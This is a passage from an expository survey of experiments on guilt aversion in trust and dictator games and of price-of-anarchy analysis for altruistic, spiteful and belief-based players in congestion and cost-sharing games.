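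Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that they could not rule this out. Adding second-order beliefs to a regression does not solve the problem. In Vanberg's data, these beliefs strongly predict rolling even after he accounts for promises and partner switching, but he notes that the relationship could reflect either guilt or false consensus.

In 2011, Charles Bellemare, Alexander Sebald and Martin Strobel tried to correct for the problem statistically, using data from a large representative sample of the Dutch population. They allowed for a correlation between people's stated beliefs and their sensitivity to guilt, and estimated that people would pay between €0.40 and €0.80 to avoid letting someone down by €1. When they ignored the correlation, the estimate based on stated beliefs roughly doubled.

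Guilt of this strength would affect behavior in some games but not others. The taxi passenger with a θ between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves no tip, because she tips only if θ is above 1. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the investor gains $10 when the trustee gives up $4, so a trustee with a θ of 0.8 rolls if τ is at least one half.

### Showing players what their partners expect

In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. To avoid false consensus, they told players what their partner had guessed. The partner's guess cannot depend on the player's inclinations, so a positive correlation between the guess and the player's choice would be good evidence of guilt.

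- In a dictator game, each dictator divided 120 Swedish kronor after reading how much the recipient thought dictators would give on average. Nobody, including the experimenters, could find out what a particular dictator gave.
- In a trust game, investors could send 50 Norwegian kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five. Trustees read their investor's guess about the most common repayment before deciding how much to return.
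- The last experiment closely followed Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages, except that trustees saw their investor's guess before choosing.

| Experiment | Pairs in the analysis | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | −0.08 |
| Trust game | 88 | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | −0.07 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the last experiment, investors whose trustees rolled had guessed 42 percent on average, compared with 46 percent for investors whose trustees did not roll. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that guilt aversion was small at best in these games and that false consensus may explain the earlier findings.

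These samples are too small to rule out a modest effect, since the 95 percent confidence intervals reach up to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.23. In the first two games, money also passes from giver to receiver one for one, so guilt as strong as Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel estimated would have no effect on someone without other motives. Guilt that strong should have had an effect in the last game, but that experiment had the fewest pairs.

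The method has drawn criticism. Experimenters did not tell partners that anyone would see their guesses, because partners could then have gained by exaggerating what they expected. The players who read the guesses learned that their partners had not known, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg worry that such players may suspect further surprises and change their behaviour. Other researchers have still used the method often.

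### Living up to expectations or exceeding them

If each player sees only one guess, the experimenter also can't observe how that player would have responded to a different one. Khalmetski, Ockenfels and Werner (2015), in *Surprising Gifts*, suspected that some people give more to a recipient who expects more, to avoid disappointing them, while others give more to a recipient who expects less, because they enjoy giving a pleasant surprise and that recipient is easier to surprise.

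In their model, a dictator gains α for each euro by which a gift exceeds what the recipient thought possible and loses β for each euro by which it falls short. The recipient has no single expectation but a range of possible gifts in mind, each with some probability. Let H be the probability that she puts on gifts smaller than the one she gets. One more euro is then worth

αH + β(1 − H)

to the dictator, before counting its cost. If she expects more, H falls and β counts for more. A dictator with β above α, who mainly wants to avoid disappointing her, therefore gives more. A dictator with α above β gives less.

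To test this, they asked 191 dictators in a Frankfurt classroom how much of €14 they would give for each of 19 possible guesses by the recipient. The recipient's actual guess then determined which of these gifts was paid. The overall results closely matched those of Ellingsen and colleagues. Dictators gave 23 percent on average, recipients expected 34 percent, and the correlation between actual guesses and gifts was −0.02.

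Individual dictators, however, did respond:

| Response as the recipient expects more | Share of dictators |
|---|---|
| Gives significantly more | 38% |
| Gives significantly less | 16% |
| No significant trend | 46% |

When Khalmetski and colleagues simulated dictators who chose at random from the observed gifts, on average about 4 percent showed a significant trend in giving as expectations rose, and the share never exceeded 9.4 percent. The 54 percent who showed such a trend in the experiment must therefore have been responding to expectations. For each extra euro expected, those who gave more as expectations rose increased their gift by €0.58 on average, and those who gave less cut it by €0.53. If everyone else ignored expectations, the average dictator would give about €0.13 more per extra euro expected. An effect this small is hard to detect when each dictator sees only one guess and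 people differ greatly in generosity.

Asking for 19 answers in a row may encourage people to vary them, because it reveals what the experimenters are interested in. That does not easily explain why one dictator in six gave less to people who expected more. The experiment also included only a dictator game, so it does not establish that opposing responses explain the null results in the two trust games.

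The same dictators provided a measure of false consensus. After choosing their gifts, but before learning their recipient's guess, they estimated the average guess. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the gifts they had chosen for guesses of that size. Their gifts were thus related to what they assumed recipients expected, but not to what their own recipients actually expected.

Khalmetski and colleagues ran three further experiments. In one, they varied whether recipients knew that dictators had seen their guesses. Dictators gave more if recipients knew, which suggests that dictators care whether a recipient will see a gift or a disappointment as deliberate. In the other two, recipients decided whether to reveal their guesses, and everyone had the same information about who would see what. The main results held in both, so they probably do not depend on hiding information from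 players.

### Which expectations count

The simplest guilt model treats every expectation alike, so a passenger with $20 should feel guilty about disappointing a driver who expects all of it. Battigalli and Dufwenberg find this implausible, since she might instead think the driver obnoxious and enjoy leaving nothing. *Facing expectations* reports a dictator experiment that supports their objection. Many dictators were willing to give what their partner expected, but only if the expectation was reasonable. If people stop responding once expectations become excessive, this would also weaken the overall correlation between expectations and gifts.

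Sensitivity to guilt also varies between people. Bracht and Regner (2013), in *Moral Emotions and Partnership*, used psychological questionnaires to measure how prone participants were to guilt. Guilt-proneness helped predict generous behaviour in a partnership game, even after accounting for second-order beliefs and promises. An independent measure is useful because people who share to avoid guilt, as the model describes, often don't feel any afterwards. Luke Chang and co-authors, who studied guilt with brain scans, therefore asked participants how guilty they would have felt if they had returned a different amount.

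Recent work still studies guilt alongside other motives. In their 2025 survey of social preferences, Fehr and Charness conclude that purely selfish people are a minority, which means that many people have reasons besides guilt to be generous. Newer publications that cite Battigalli and Dufwenberg's survey include a 2025 article by Battigalli, Di Bartolomeo and Papa on guilt and inequality in dictator games, and a 2026 working paper by Francesco Cinnirella and colleagues on guilt and contributions to public goods among Catholics and Protestants.

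### Expectations as distinct from intentions

Guilt and reciprocity both make behaviour depend on second-order beliefs, but in the trust game, a stronger belief that the investor expects cooperation makes a guilt-averse trustee more likely to cooperate and a reciprocal trustee less likely to. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, the trustee cooperates by choosing to roll, and τ is the probability of rolling that the trustee thinks the investor expects. An investor who joins therefore intends to give the trustee 14 − 4τ instead of 5. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of sequential reciprocity, the kindness of joining is half the difference, 4.5 − 2τ. As in the wage game, kindness falls as the first mover expects more in return. The trustee rolls if Y, the sensitivity to reciprocity, times this kindness is at least 0.4.

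If τ rises from one half to 1, the θ needed for a guilt-averse trustee to roll falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while the Y needed for a reciprocating trustee rises from about 0.11 to 0.16. As Charness and Dufwenberg point out, a believed promise therefore gives someone who only reciprocates kindness a reason to break it, so reciprocity alone cannot explain why promises make people more trustworthy.

Models without second-order beliefs do no better. In models based only on the distribution of money, messages should have no effect, since they do not change the payoffs. Charness and Dufwenberg think Levine's model may better explain the effect of messages, because what people write can reveal their type. But with Levine's parameters, nobody would roll. Rolling requires a weight of at least 0.4 on the investor's payoff, and even an altruist facing a known altruist has a weight of only 0.29.

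The positive correlations in trust games do not prove that guilt is stronger than reciprocity, because false consensus also makes the correlations more positive and could hide reciprocity. The dictator game is more informative because the recipient has done nothing, so the dictator has no kindness to return. Dictators who adjust their gifts to her expectations must care about those expectations or about what she will think of them.

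The evidence therefore supports second-order beliefs as a motive separate from the wish to repay good or bad intentions, but not the simple guilt model in which everyone gives more when others expect more. In the best test, about half of people responded to expectations, and nearly a third of those gave less when more was expected. Having made the promise oneself appears to matter more than knowing that the other person expects it to be kept. Researchers estimating the strength of guilt also need to vary what partners expect, because asking people what they think is expected of them makes guilt look stronger than it is.

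## How efficiency is analysed when altruism is a fixed weight

Experimenters mostly want to know what motivates people. The computer scientists who study efficiency, in a field called algorithmic game theory, usually take the motives as given. They judge an outcome by its social cost, normally the sum of all players' material costs, or by its social welfare if players receive payoffs. Two ratios compare equilibria with the best possible outcome:

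- The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost.
- The price of stability is the social cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost.

For payoffs, both ratios divide the best possible welfare by the welfare in equilibrium, so they are always at least 1. In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, selfish players get 2X in total in the only equilibrium but could get 8X, so both ratios are 4. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the largest value that any game in the class can reach. This bound holds whichever equilibrium the players reach.

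### Perceived cost

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, give each player a perceived cost:

(1 − α) × own cost + α × social cost

Here α ranges from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a fully altruistic one. If the social cost is the sum of everyone's costs, the formula equals the player's own cost plus α times the others' costs, so α is the fixed weight the player puts on others' costs. Chen and colleagues judged belief-based models perhaps less directly suited to this kind of analysis.

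Altruism affects what players do but not how efficiency is measured, because the social cost still counts only material costs. If all n players have the same altruism weight α, using perceived costs instead would not change how outcomes compare, since the sum of perceived costs is always 1 − α + αn times the material total.

### The smoothness argument

Most price-of-anarchy bounds for these games use smoothness, a template that Tim Roughgarden published in 2009 and Chen and colleagues adapted to altruists. Let s be an equilibrium, s* the best possible outcome, and s[i] the outcome in which only player i switches from s to their part of s*. Let C be the social cost, Cᵢ player i's cost, and Rᵢ the total cost of everyone else.

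**1. Nobody gains by switching.** Since s is an equilibrium, each player satisfies

Cᵢ(s) + αRᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s[i]) + αRᵢ(s[i])

This step works only if perceived cost depends on the strategy profile alone, so that the strategies in s[i] determine the value of the right-hand side. They would not do so in Rabin's battle of the sexes, because player 1's utility from joining player 2 at the boxing also depends on whether they expected to meet there.

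**2. Rearrange.** Moving the others' costs to the right gives

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s[i]) + α[Rᵢ(s[i]) − Rᵢ(s)]

The bracket contains only material costs, and the altruism weight α that multiplies it is the same in every equilibrium of the game. With Rabin's preferences, the weight can be positive in one equilibrium and negative in another.

**3. Add up.** Summing over all players turns the left-hand side into the social cost:

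C(s) ≤ sum over i of { Cᵢ(s[i]) + α[Rᵢ(s[i]) − Rᵢ(s)] }

This is plain addition and needs no further assumption about preferences.

**4. Bound the sum.** The game is smooth if there are numbers λ and μ, with μ below 1, such that the sum in step 3 is at most λC(s*) + μC(s) for every pair of outcomes s and s*. The analyst proves this from the structure of the costs, without finding the equilibria. Perceived costs must again depend only on the strategy profile, because the inequality has to be defined at outcomes that are not equilibria. Beliefs have to be correct only in equilibrium, so what players believe at other outcomes is unspecified.

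**5. Solve.** Steps 3 and 4 give C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and therefore

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(s*)

The price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The argument uses equilibrium only in step 1, so it also covers weaker kinds of stability. One is the coarse correlated equilibrium, a random draw of outcomes such that no player would do better by committing to a single strategy before the draw. Another is repeated play in which each player does about as well on average, over time, as their best single strategy would have done. For random outcomes, we can average each line of the argument because the perceived cost of an outcome, unlike the man's utility in the bravery game, does not depend on how likely people thought it was. Chen and colleagues call the best bound this method can give the robust price of anarchy.

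### Ten players sharing a cost

In a cost-sharing game, players choose resources and split the cost of each one equally among its users. Suppose each player counts their own cost in full and gives the other players' total cost a weight of α. Ten players share a resource that costs 10, so each pays 1, while another resource that costs 1 − α could serve all of them. A player who switches alone saves α, but the nine who stay must still cover the full 10, so together they pay 1 more. The switching player gives this increase a weight of α, which exactly cancels the saving. Nobody gains by switching alone, so sharing the expensive resource is an equilibrium, and the players pay 10/(1 − α) times as much as they need to.

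| α | Cost of the cheap resource | Leaver's own saving | Extra cost to the others | Equilibrium cost ÷ best cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 100 |

Altruism reduces efficiency here because an altruistic player is reluctant to leave and increase the others' costs. A selfish player would leave as soon as the other resource cost less than 1.

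A smoothness argument shows that no cost-sharing game has a higher price of anarchy than this example. When a player switches to their part of the optimum, the social cost rises by at most the cost of any resources they now use that no one else was using, and they pay for those in full. Their new payments are at most n times what they would pay in the optimum, because at most n players share each resource. Summing over the players gives λ = n and μ = α, so the price of anarchy is at most n/(1 − α), which the example reaches.

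All ten players using the cheap resource is also an equilibrium, since anyone who left would pay 10 alone. The price of stability in this game is therefore 1. Chen and colleagues show that in cost-sharing games generally, the price of stability is at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α, where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this bound falls from about 2.93 with selfish players (α = 0) to about 1.96 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1.

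The proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each outcome. When one player switches strategy, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's perceived cost, so the outcome with the lowest potential is an equilibrium. The potential always lies between the social cost and (1 − α)Hₙ + α times the social cost, so the social cost of this equilibrium is at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α times the optimum. This method, too, requires perceived cost to depend only on the outcome.

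### Congestion

In a congestion game, players choose resources such as roads, and the delay on each resource grows as more players use it. The game is linear if each additional user of a resource adds the same amount to every user's delay. Chen and colleagues credit Hoefer and Skopalik's *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008) with proving that linear congestion games with altruistic players always have an equilibrium without randomisation. With other delay functions, such an equilibrium may not exist.

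The price of anarchy of linear congestion games is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0) to 3 for full altruists (α = 1). Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors derived the formula in 2010 for equilibria without randomisation, and Chen and colleagues showed that it also holds for the weaker kinds of stability described above.

Three drivers are enough to reach it. Each driver's travel time on a side road equals the number of people on it, and on a main road it equals (1 + α) times that number.

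- Each driver's short route uses one main road and one side road, and no two short routes overlap. If everyone takes the short route, each pays 2 + α.
- Each driver's long route uses the two main roads on the other drivers' short routes, plus one of their side roads. If everyone takes the long route, there are two drivers on each main road and one on each side road, and each driver pays 5 + 4α.

Suppose all three drivers take the long route and one switches to the short one. That driver joins two others on a main road and one other on a side road, at a cost of 3(1 + α) + 2 = 5 + 3α. This is α less than before, but the other two drivers' costs rise by 1 in total. The driver gives that increase a weight of α, so the two effects cancel, as in the cost-sharing game, and nobody switches.

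The price of stability falls as players become more altruistic. Chen and colleagues bound it above by 2/(1 + α), and *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2017) gives the exact value, (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α). This is about 1.58 for selfish players, 1.22 at α = 1/2 and 1 for full altruists. If everyone minimises the social cost, the optimum is an equilibrium because nobody can improve on it. But a worse outcome can also be an equilibrium if improving it requires several players to move together.

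### When altruism does no harm

| Class of games | Price of anarchy | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing, n players | n/(1 − α) | n | 2n | unbounded |
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Symmetric singleton linear congestion | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In a utility game, players choose resources, and welfare depends only on which resources at least one player has chosen, with diminishing returns. Each player's payoff is at least what they add to welfare. Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is 2 for any altruism weights, even if they differ between players.

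Their example can be described with two districts, where welfare is the number of districts served. Player 1 must serve one of them and earns 1 either way. Player 2 can serve district 1 or stay out, and earns 1 only by serving it alone. If player 1 serves district 1 and player 2 stays out, welfare is 1, although it could be 2. Neither player can raise welfare by moving alone, so an altruist has no more reason to move than a selfish player.

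Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, explain why altruism has no effect in such cases. If each player's cost is exactly what their presence adds to the social cost, then everyone else's total cost equals the social cost without that player, which the player's choice does not affect. The bracket in step 2 is therefore always zero, so α drops out and the smoothness bound is the same for any weight, including a negative one. Utility games are close enough to this case to inherit the bound of 2.

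Altruism improves efficiency in symmetric singleton games, where every player picks one resource from the same list. Suppose two players, who each put weight α on the other's cost, choose between a road that always costs 2 + α and a road that costs each user the number of people on it. If both take the second road, each has a cost of 2. A player who moves to the first road raises their own cost by α and lowers the other's by 1, so neither gains by moving. The total cost is 4, but it would be 3 + α if one player moved. A more altruistic player would move, and when α is 1, every equilibrium without randomisation is optimal. Because each player uses only one resource, moving one player from an overcrowded resource to a less crowded one is enough to lower the total cost.

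The benefit of altruism disappears if players randomise. Suppose m players each pick one of m identical roads at random. The expected total cost is 2m − 1, compared with m if each player takes a different road. No player can do better by switching, at any level of altruism, because every road has the same expected traffic. The ratio approaches 2 as m grows, so the price of anarchy for randomised equilibria is at least 2. Smoothness bounds also apply to these equilibria, so the smoothness method cannot prove a bound of 4/(3 + α).

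The shape of the network can also prevent altruism from reducing worst-case efficiency. Kleer and Schäfer prove that if every equilibrium of a class of congestion games is optimal under full altruism, the price of anarchy never rises as the altruism weight α goes from 0 to 1. This result covers symmetric games on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side.

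### Spite

In congestion games, a player who puts a negative weight on others' costs perceives crowded roads as less costly. Suppose x people use a road that costs each of them x. Each user adds 1 to the cost of every other user, so a player with weight α perceives the road's cost as x + α(x − 1), which equals 1 + (1 + α)(x − 1). Kleer and Schäfer analyse this formula for all α ≥ −1, which covers spite as well as altruism.

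They find that the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is lowest, at about 2.155, when α is about −0.375. The example with three drivers shows how spite can help. When costs equal the number of users, a driver who switches from the long route to the short one has a cost of 5 either way but adds 1 to the others' costs. A selfish driver (α = 0) is therefore indifferent, but a slightly spiteful one switches, so the bad outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

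The price of stability rises from about 1.58 to 2.013 at the same point, so this is hardly an argument for spite. With stronger spite the price of anarchy also rises again, and it grows without bound as α approaches −1. At α = −1, a player's pleasure at slowing others down exactly offsets the delay those others cause, so all roads seem equally good. If n players all choose the same one of n identical roads, the total delay is n², when it could be n. Kleer and Schäfer left open the exact price of anarchy for strongly spiteful players, and *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* supplies the missing bound.

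### Unequal weights and tribes

Most of the bounds so far assume that all players have the same weight. Chen and colleagues' general bound for linear congestion games depends on the highest and lowest weights, and reaches 7 if some players are fully altruistic and others selfish. Rahn and Schäfer lower the 7 to 17/3 (about 5.67). Their bound holds for any weights between 0 and 1, even if a player cares about some people more than others. Some patterns of friendship reach this bound. In the worst case they construct, players care only about the people they would inconvenience by switching to their strategy in the optimum.

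In *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019) study players who care about members of their own tribe as much as themselves and about nobody else. The price of anarchy for such players, known as the price of tribalism, is 4 in linear congestion games, compared with 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for full altruists.

They also analyse a game in which people join one of two cliques and benefit only from friends in the same clique. Suppose Ann and Amy belong to one tribe and Bob and Ben to another. Friendship within a tribe is worth 1 to each friend. Ann and Bob's friendship is worth 2 to each of them, and so is Amy and Ben's. Everyone gets 1 if the tribes form separate cliques and 3 if all four people join the same clique.

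| If Ann joins the other clique | Change |
|---|---|
| Ann | +2 − 1 |
| Amy | −1 |
| Bob | +2 |

A selfish Ann would move because she gains 1, and a fully altruistic Ann would move because the group gains 2. A tribal Ann counts her own gain and Amy's loss but not Bob's gain, so she has no reason to move. The price of anarchy for this kind of game is 2 with selfish or fully altruistic players and 3 with tribal ones.

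Mixed populations can also do badly when there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic. In this setting, Chen and Kempe (2008) prove in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* that the price of anarchy is at most 1/β on any network if every driver gives a weight of at least β to the delay they cause others. This bound guarantees nothing if some drivers are selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) shows that if delays rise steeply with traffic, even a small share of selfish drivers can make the worst case for a mixed population worse than for an entirely selfish one. This can happen with only three parallel routes.

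*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) shows that even a few altruists are guaranteed to reduce congestion on a series-parallel network if all drivers can use every route and no part of the network behaves as in Braess's paradox, where an extra road slows everyone down. For games in which each player picks one resource from a common list, *Altruism and its impact on the price of anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) derives efficiency bounds that improve as the average level of altruism rises.

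### How much altruism a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a multiple of social welfare to every player's payoff. The game's selfishness level is the smallest multiple for which some optimal outcome becomes an equilibrium. A level of L corresponds to a weight of L/(1 + L) on other players' payoffs.

To find the level, one takes an optimal outcome and, for each deviation that would benefit the player making it, divides that player's gain by the resulting loss in social welfare. The level is the largest of these ratios. If several outcomes are optimal, one excludes any from which a player would gain by moving to another optimal outcome, then uses the remaining outcome that gives the lowest level.

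In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2X and lowers total welfare by 2X, from 8X to 6X. The selfishness level is the ratio of these two amounts, 1, which corresponds to a weight of one half on the other player's payoff, the same threshold as for cooperating with a cooperator. In the four-person public goods game with a return of 0.75, a player who keeps a token gains 0.25 and lowers the group's total payoff by 2, so the selfishness level is 1/8. This corresponds to a weight of one ninth, above which people contribute and the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 1.

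For some games no amount of altruism is enough, and the selfishness level is infinite. In matching pennies, the players' payoffs always sum to zero, so adding a multiple of welfare to each payoff changes nothing, and the game still has no equilibrium without randomisation. The selfishness level is also infinite for the standard models of firms competing on price or quantity.

The selfishness level is unrelated to the price of anarchy. The game in which ten players share a cost has a selfishness level of 0, because using the cheap resource together is already an equilibrium, but its price of anarchy is at least 10. Adding a constant to every payoff also affects the two measures differently. In the prisoner's dilemma with X = 1, adding 1 to every payoff leaves the selfishness level at 1 but lowers the price of anarchy from 8/2 = 4 to 10/4 = 2.5.

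### Exact bounds and joint moves

Smoothness gives the exact price of anarchy for some classes of games but not for all. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) computes exact values by solving a linear program. The method covers altruists in congestion games, and it reproduces the known formulas and fills gaps between them for games with 20 users. Milchtaich studies the effect of altruism in a given congestion game instead of the worst case for a class, and asks whether a higher common weight on social welfare always raises welfare in equilibrium.

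Researchers have also asked what objective a designer should give to players who can only change their strategies individually, such as the parts of an automated system. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) notes that minimising the social cost is a poor objective in linear congestion games, because it gives a price of anarchy of 3, while the best objective gives about 2.012. The paper also studies how much players must collaborate before altruism does better than selfishness.

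In the cost-sharing example, deviations by pairs are enough to rule out the equilibrium that costs 20 times the optimum. Take α = 1/2 and suppose two of the ten players leave together for the resource that costs 0.5. Each leaver pays 0.25 instead of 1, saving 0.75. The eight who stay pay 2 more in total and the other leaver saves 0.75, so the others' costs rise by 1.25, which α weights to 0.625. Each leaver therefore gains 0.125 overall.

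## Efficiency analysis with belief-based preferences: what blocks it and what has been done

Chen and colleagues discuss belief-based models in a few lines. They note that players in the models of Levine, Rabin, and Geanakoplos and co-authors form beliefs about other players, and conclude that these models suit experimental work but are "perhaps not as directly suited for the type of analysis in this paper". They don't say which step of their analysis would fail with these models.

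How much belief-based preferences hinder efficiency analysis depends on the kind of analysis. With some extra work, one can still find the equilibria of a particular game and compare them with the best possible outcome. Proving a bound for a whole class of games without finding any equilibria, as the smoothness argument does, is much harder with Rabin's preferences but not with Levine's.

### Finding the equilibria of a given game

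Kwiatkowska and colleagues built a tool for the first kind of analysis by extending PRISM-games, a program that verifies systems with several decision-makers. For every combination of actions that the players might use with positive probability, the tool looks for the probabilities that give the highest total utility. Under these probabilities, the actions a player uses must be equally good for that player, and no unused action may be better. Beliefs are correct in equilibrium, so the tool replaces them with the actual probabilities.

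The result is the psychological Nash equilibrium with the highest total utility, which is close to what a price of stability requires. But the method runs quickly only on small games. Two players with two actions each have 9 combinations to check, and with ten actions each they have more than a million. For games with several stages, the tool works backwards from the end, which requires feelings at each stage to depend only on what happens at that stage, so it cannot model a worker who resents a low wage paid earlier.

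### The same games with different preferences

Rabin's prisoner's dilemma can be solved by hand. The players get 8X in total if both cooperate, 6X if only one does, and 2X if both defect. The table compares the highest possible total with the totals in the best and worst equilibria in which no player randomises.

| Preferences | Ratio for the worst equilibrium | Ratio for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
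| Fixed weight below 1/5 (including selfish) | 4 | 4 |
| Fixed weight between 1/5 and 1/2 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Fixed weight above 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rabin, X at most 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rabin, X above 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sequential reciprocity, X at least 1/(4Y) | 4 | 1 |
| Sequential reciprocity, X below 1/(4Y) | 4 | 4 |
| Levine's estimated types | 4 | 4 |

Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma if players put enough fixed weight on each other's payoffs. At intermediate weights, one player cooperates and the other defects in equilibrium. With Rabin's preferences, mutual defection is an equilibrium at every payoff scale, so the worst-case efficiency ratio never improves. Goodwill between the players adds a better equilibrium only when the stakes are low.

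In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model of sequential reciprocity, cooperation becomes an equilibrium when the stakes, X, are high. If both players cooperate, each has a kindness of 2X, and defecting would change a player's own kindness to −2X. Cooperating therefore adds 8YX² to a player's reciprocity payoff, where Y is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity, and costs 2X in material payoff. Players cooperate if X is at least 1/(4Y). The two reciprocity models thus make opposite predictions about whether raising the stakes helps or hurts cooperation.

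With Levine's parameters, everyone defects, because helping a defector requires a weight of 0.2, and even an altruist puts a weight of only about 0.13 on a stranger.

In the battle of the sexes, selfish players who don't randomise end up at the same event, which gives them the maximum total of 3X, so both ratios are 1. With Rabin's preferences and X at most 1, there is also a hostile equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite event and gets nothing. The worst ratio is then 3X divided by zero, so it has no upper limit. With fixed weights, this equilibrium exists only if both players' weights are −1/2 or below.

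The same problem arises in the linear congestion games of the previous section. Suppose two drivers can each take a shared road, where each driver's cost is half the number of drivers on it, or their own private road, which has a cost of 0.01. Selfish drivers take their private roads. Now suppose both drivers take the shared road and both expect this. Each has a cost of 1. A driver who left would cut their own cost to 0.01 and the other's to 0.5, so staying is wasteful and has a kindness of −1. Staying gives a utility of −1 − 1 × (1 − 1) = −1, and leaving gives −0.01 − 1 × (1 + 0) = −1.01. Both drivers therefore stay on the shared road out of spite, and each has 100 times the cost they would have on a private road.

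Making the private road faster can make the ratio arbitrarily large. With a common fixed weight between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is at most 3, but with Rabin's preferences it is unbounded, even for two drivers. Few real drivers would behave like this, but a worst-case bound has to cover every equilibrium of the model.

### How much a player gives up in a fairness equilibrium

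Part of the analysis still works because the emotional part of Rabin's utility function, perceived kindness × (1 + own kindness), is bounded. When a player considers switching strategies, perceived kindness stays fixed at a number between −1 and 1/2, and own kindness can change by at most 3/2, from −1 to 1/2. The emotional part of utility therefore changes by at most 3/2, so a player in a fairness equilibrium can never gain more than 3/2 in material payoff by switching. This makes every fairness equilibrium an approximate Nash equilibrium of the material game.

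Being kind requires a sacrifice, so the materially best switch always has a kindness between −1/2 and 0. This gives a better bound.

- A player who feels badly treated can raise their own kindness by at most 1 through this switch, from −1 to 0. They therefore give up at most 1 in material payoff.
- A player who feels well treated can lower their own kindness by at most 1, from 1/2 to −1/2, and perceived kindness is at most 1/2. They therefore give up at most 1/2.

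Rabin's examples reach both limits. Each player gives up 1 in the hostile equilibrium at X = 1, and 2X = 1/2 in mutual cooperation at X = 1/4.

This fits into the smoothness argument. For selfish players in a linear congestion game, the argument shows that the equilibrium cost C is at most 5/3 of the optimal cost C* plus 1/3 of C, which gives a ratio of 2.5. With two of Rabin's players, we add 1 for each:

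C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C + 2, and so C ≤ 2.5C* + 3

| Optimal cost C* | Upper bound on C/C* |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 152.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 2.51 |

The bound is useful when the stakes are large but nearly useless when they are small, as in the two-driver example, where C* is 0.02. It doesn't give a price of anarchy for the whole class, because dividing all delays in a linear congestion game by a thousand gives another linear congestion game with smaller stakes. One could consider only games whose optimal cost exceeds some minimum, but Rabin does not say how much money one unit of payoff stands for, so we don't know where to set that minimum.

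If feelings grow with the stakes but less than proportionally, as Rabin suggests, the extra term still becomes negligible in large games. It would not if they grew in proportion. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, feelings grow with the square of the stakes, so ignoring the term becomes a worse approximation as the stakes rise.

### Other obstacles

The belief-based models do not all have the same difficulties.

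| | Rabin | Sequential reciprocity | Levine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can have both good and bad equilibria | yes | yes | yes |
| Equilibria change when all payoffs are multiplied by the same number | yes | yes | no |
| Covers more than two players | no | yes | yes |
| An equilibrium always exists | unproved | yes | yes |
| Players must know the distribution of types | no | no | yes |
| Actions alone determine regret in repeated play | no | no | yes, given the types |

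**Multiple equilibria.** The framework of Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti allows any emotion, so a useful bound on the price of anarchy in psychological games has to assume something about the emotions involved. If players have a strong enough dislike of departing from what others expect of them, every outcome of every game is an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy just compares the worst outcome with the best. Having many equilibria can also be harmless, as with the taxi passenger with $20. She has 21 equilibria, but a tip only moves money from her to the driver, so the material total is the same in all of them and the price of anarchy is 1.

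**Many players.** Congestion and cost-sharing games usually have many players, and Rabin's model has two. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) extends reciprocity to larger groups, much as Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger do, by adding up one term for each of a player's neighbours. If we added up Rabin's bounded terms in this way, each of n players could give up as much as 3/2 for each of the others. The bound for linear congestion games would become

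C ≤ 2.5C* + 2.25n(n − 1)

If the optimal cost is 225 per player, this gives a ratio of 2.51 for two players and 3.5 for 101 players. The bound stays useful only if the stakes for each person grow with the size of the group.

Charness and Rabin's model for groups is closer to the models computer scientists use. As *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) describes it, a player's utility is a weighted average of their own payoff and a measure of social welfare, which combines the lowest payoff in the group with the total. If the lowest payoff has no weight, this is Chen and colleagues' formula with payoffs in place of costs. If players withdraw goodwill from people who behave badly, the formulas no longer match, because the weights then depend on the equilibrium.

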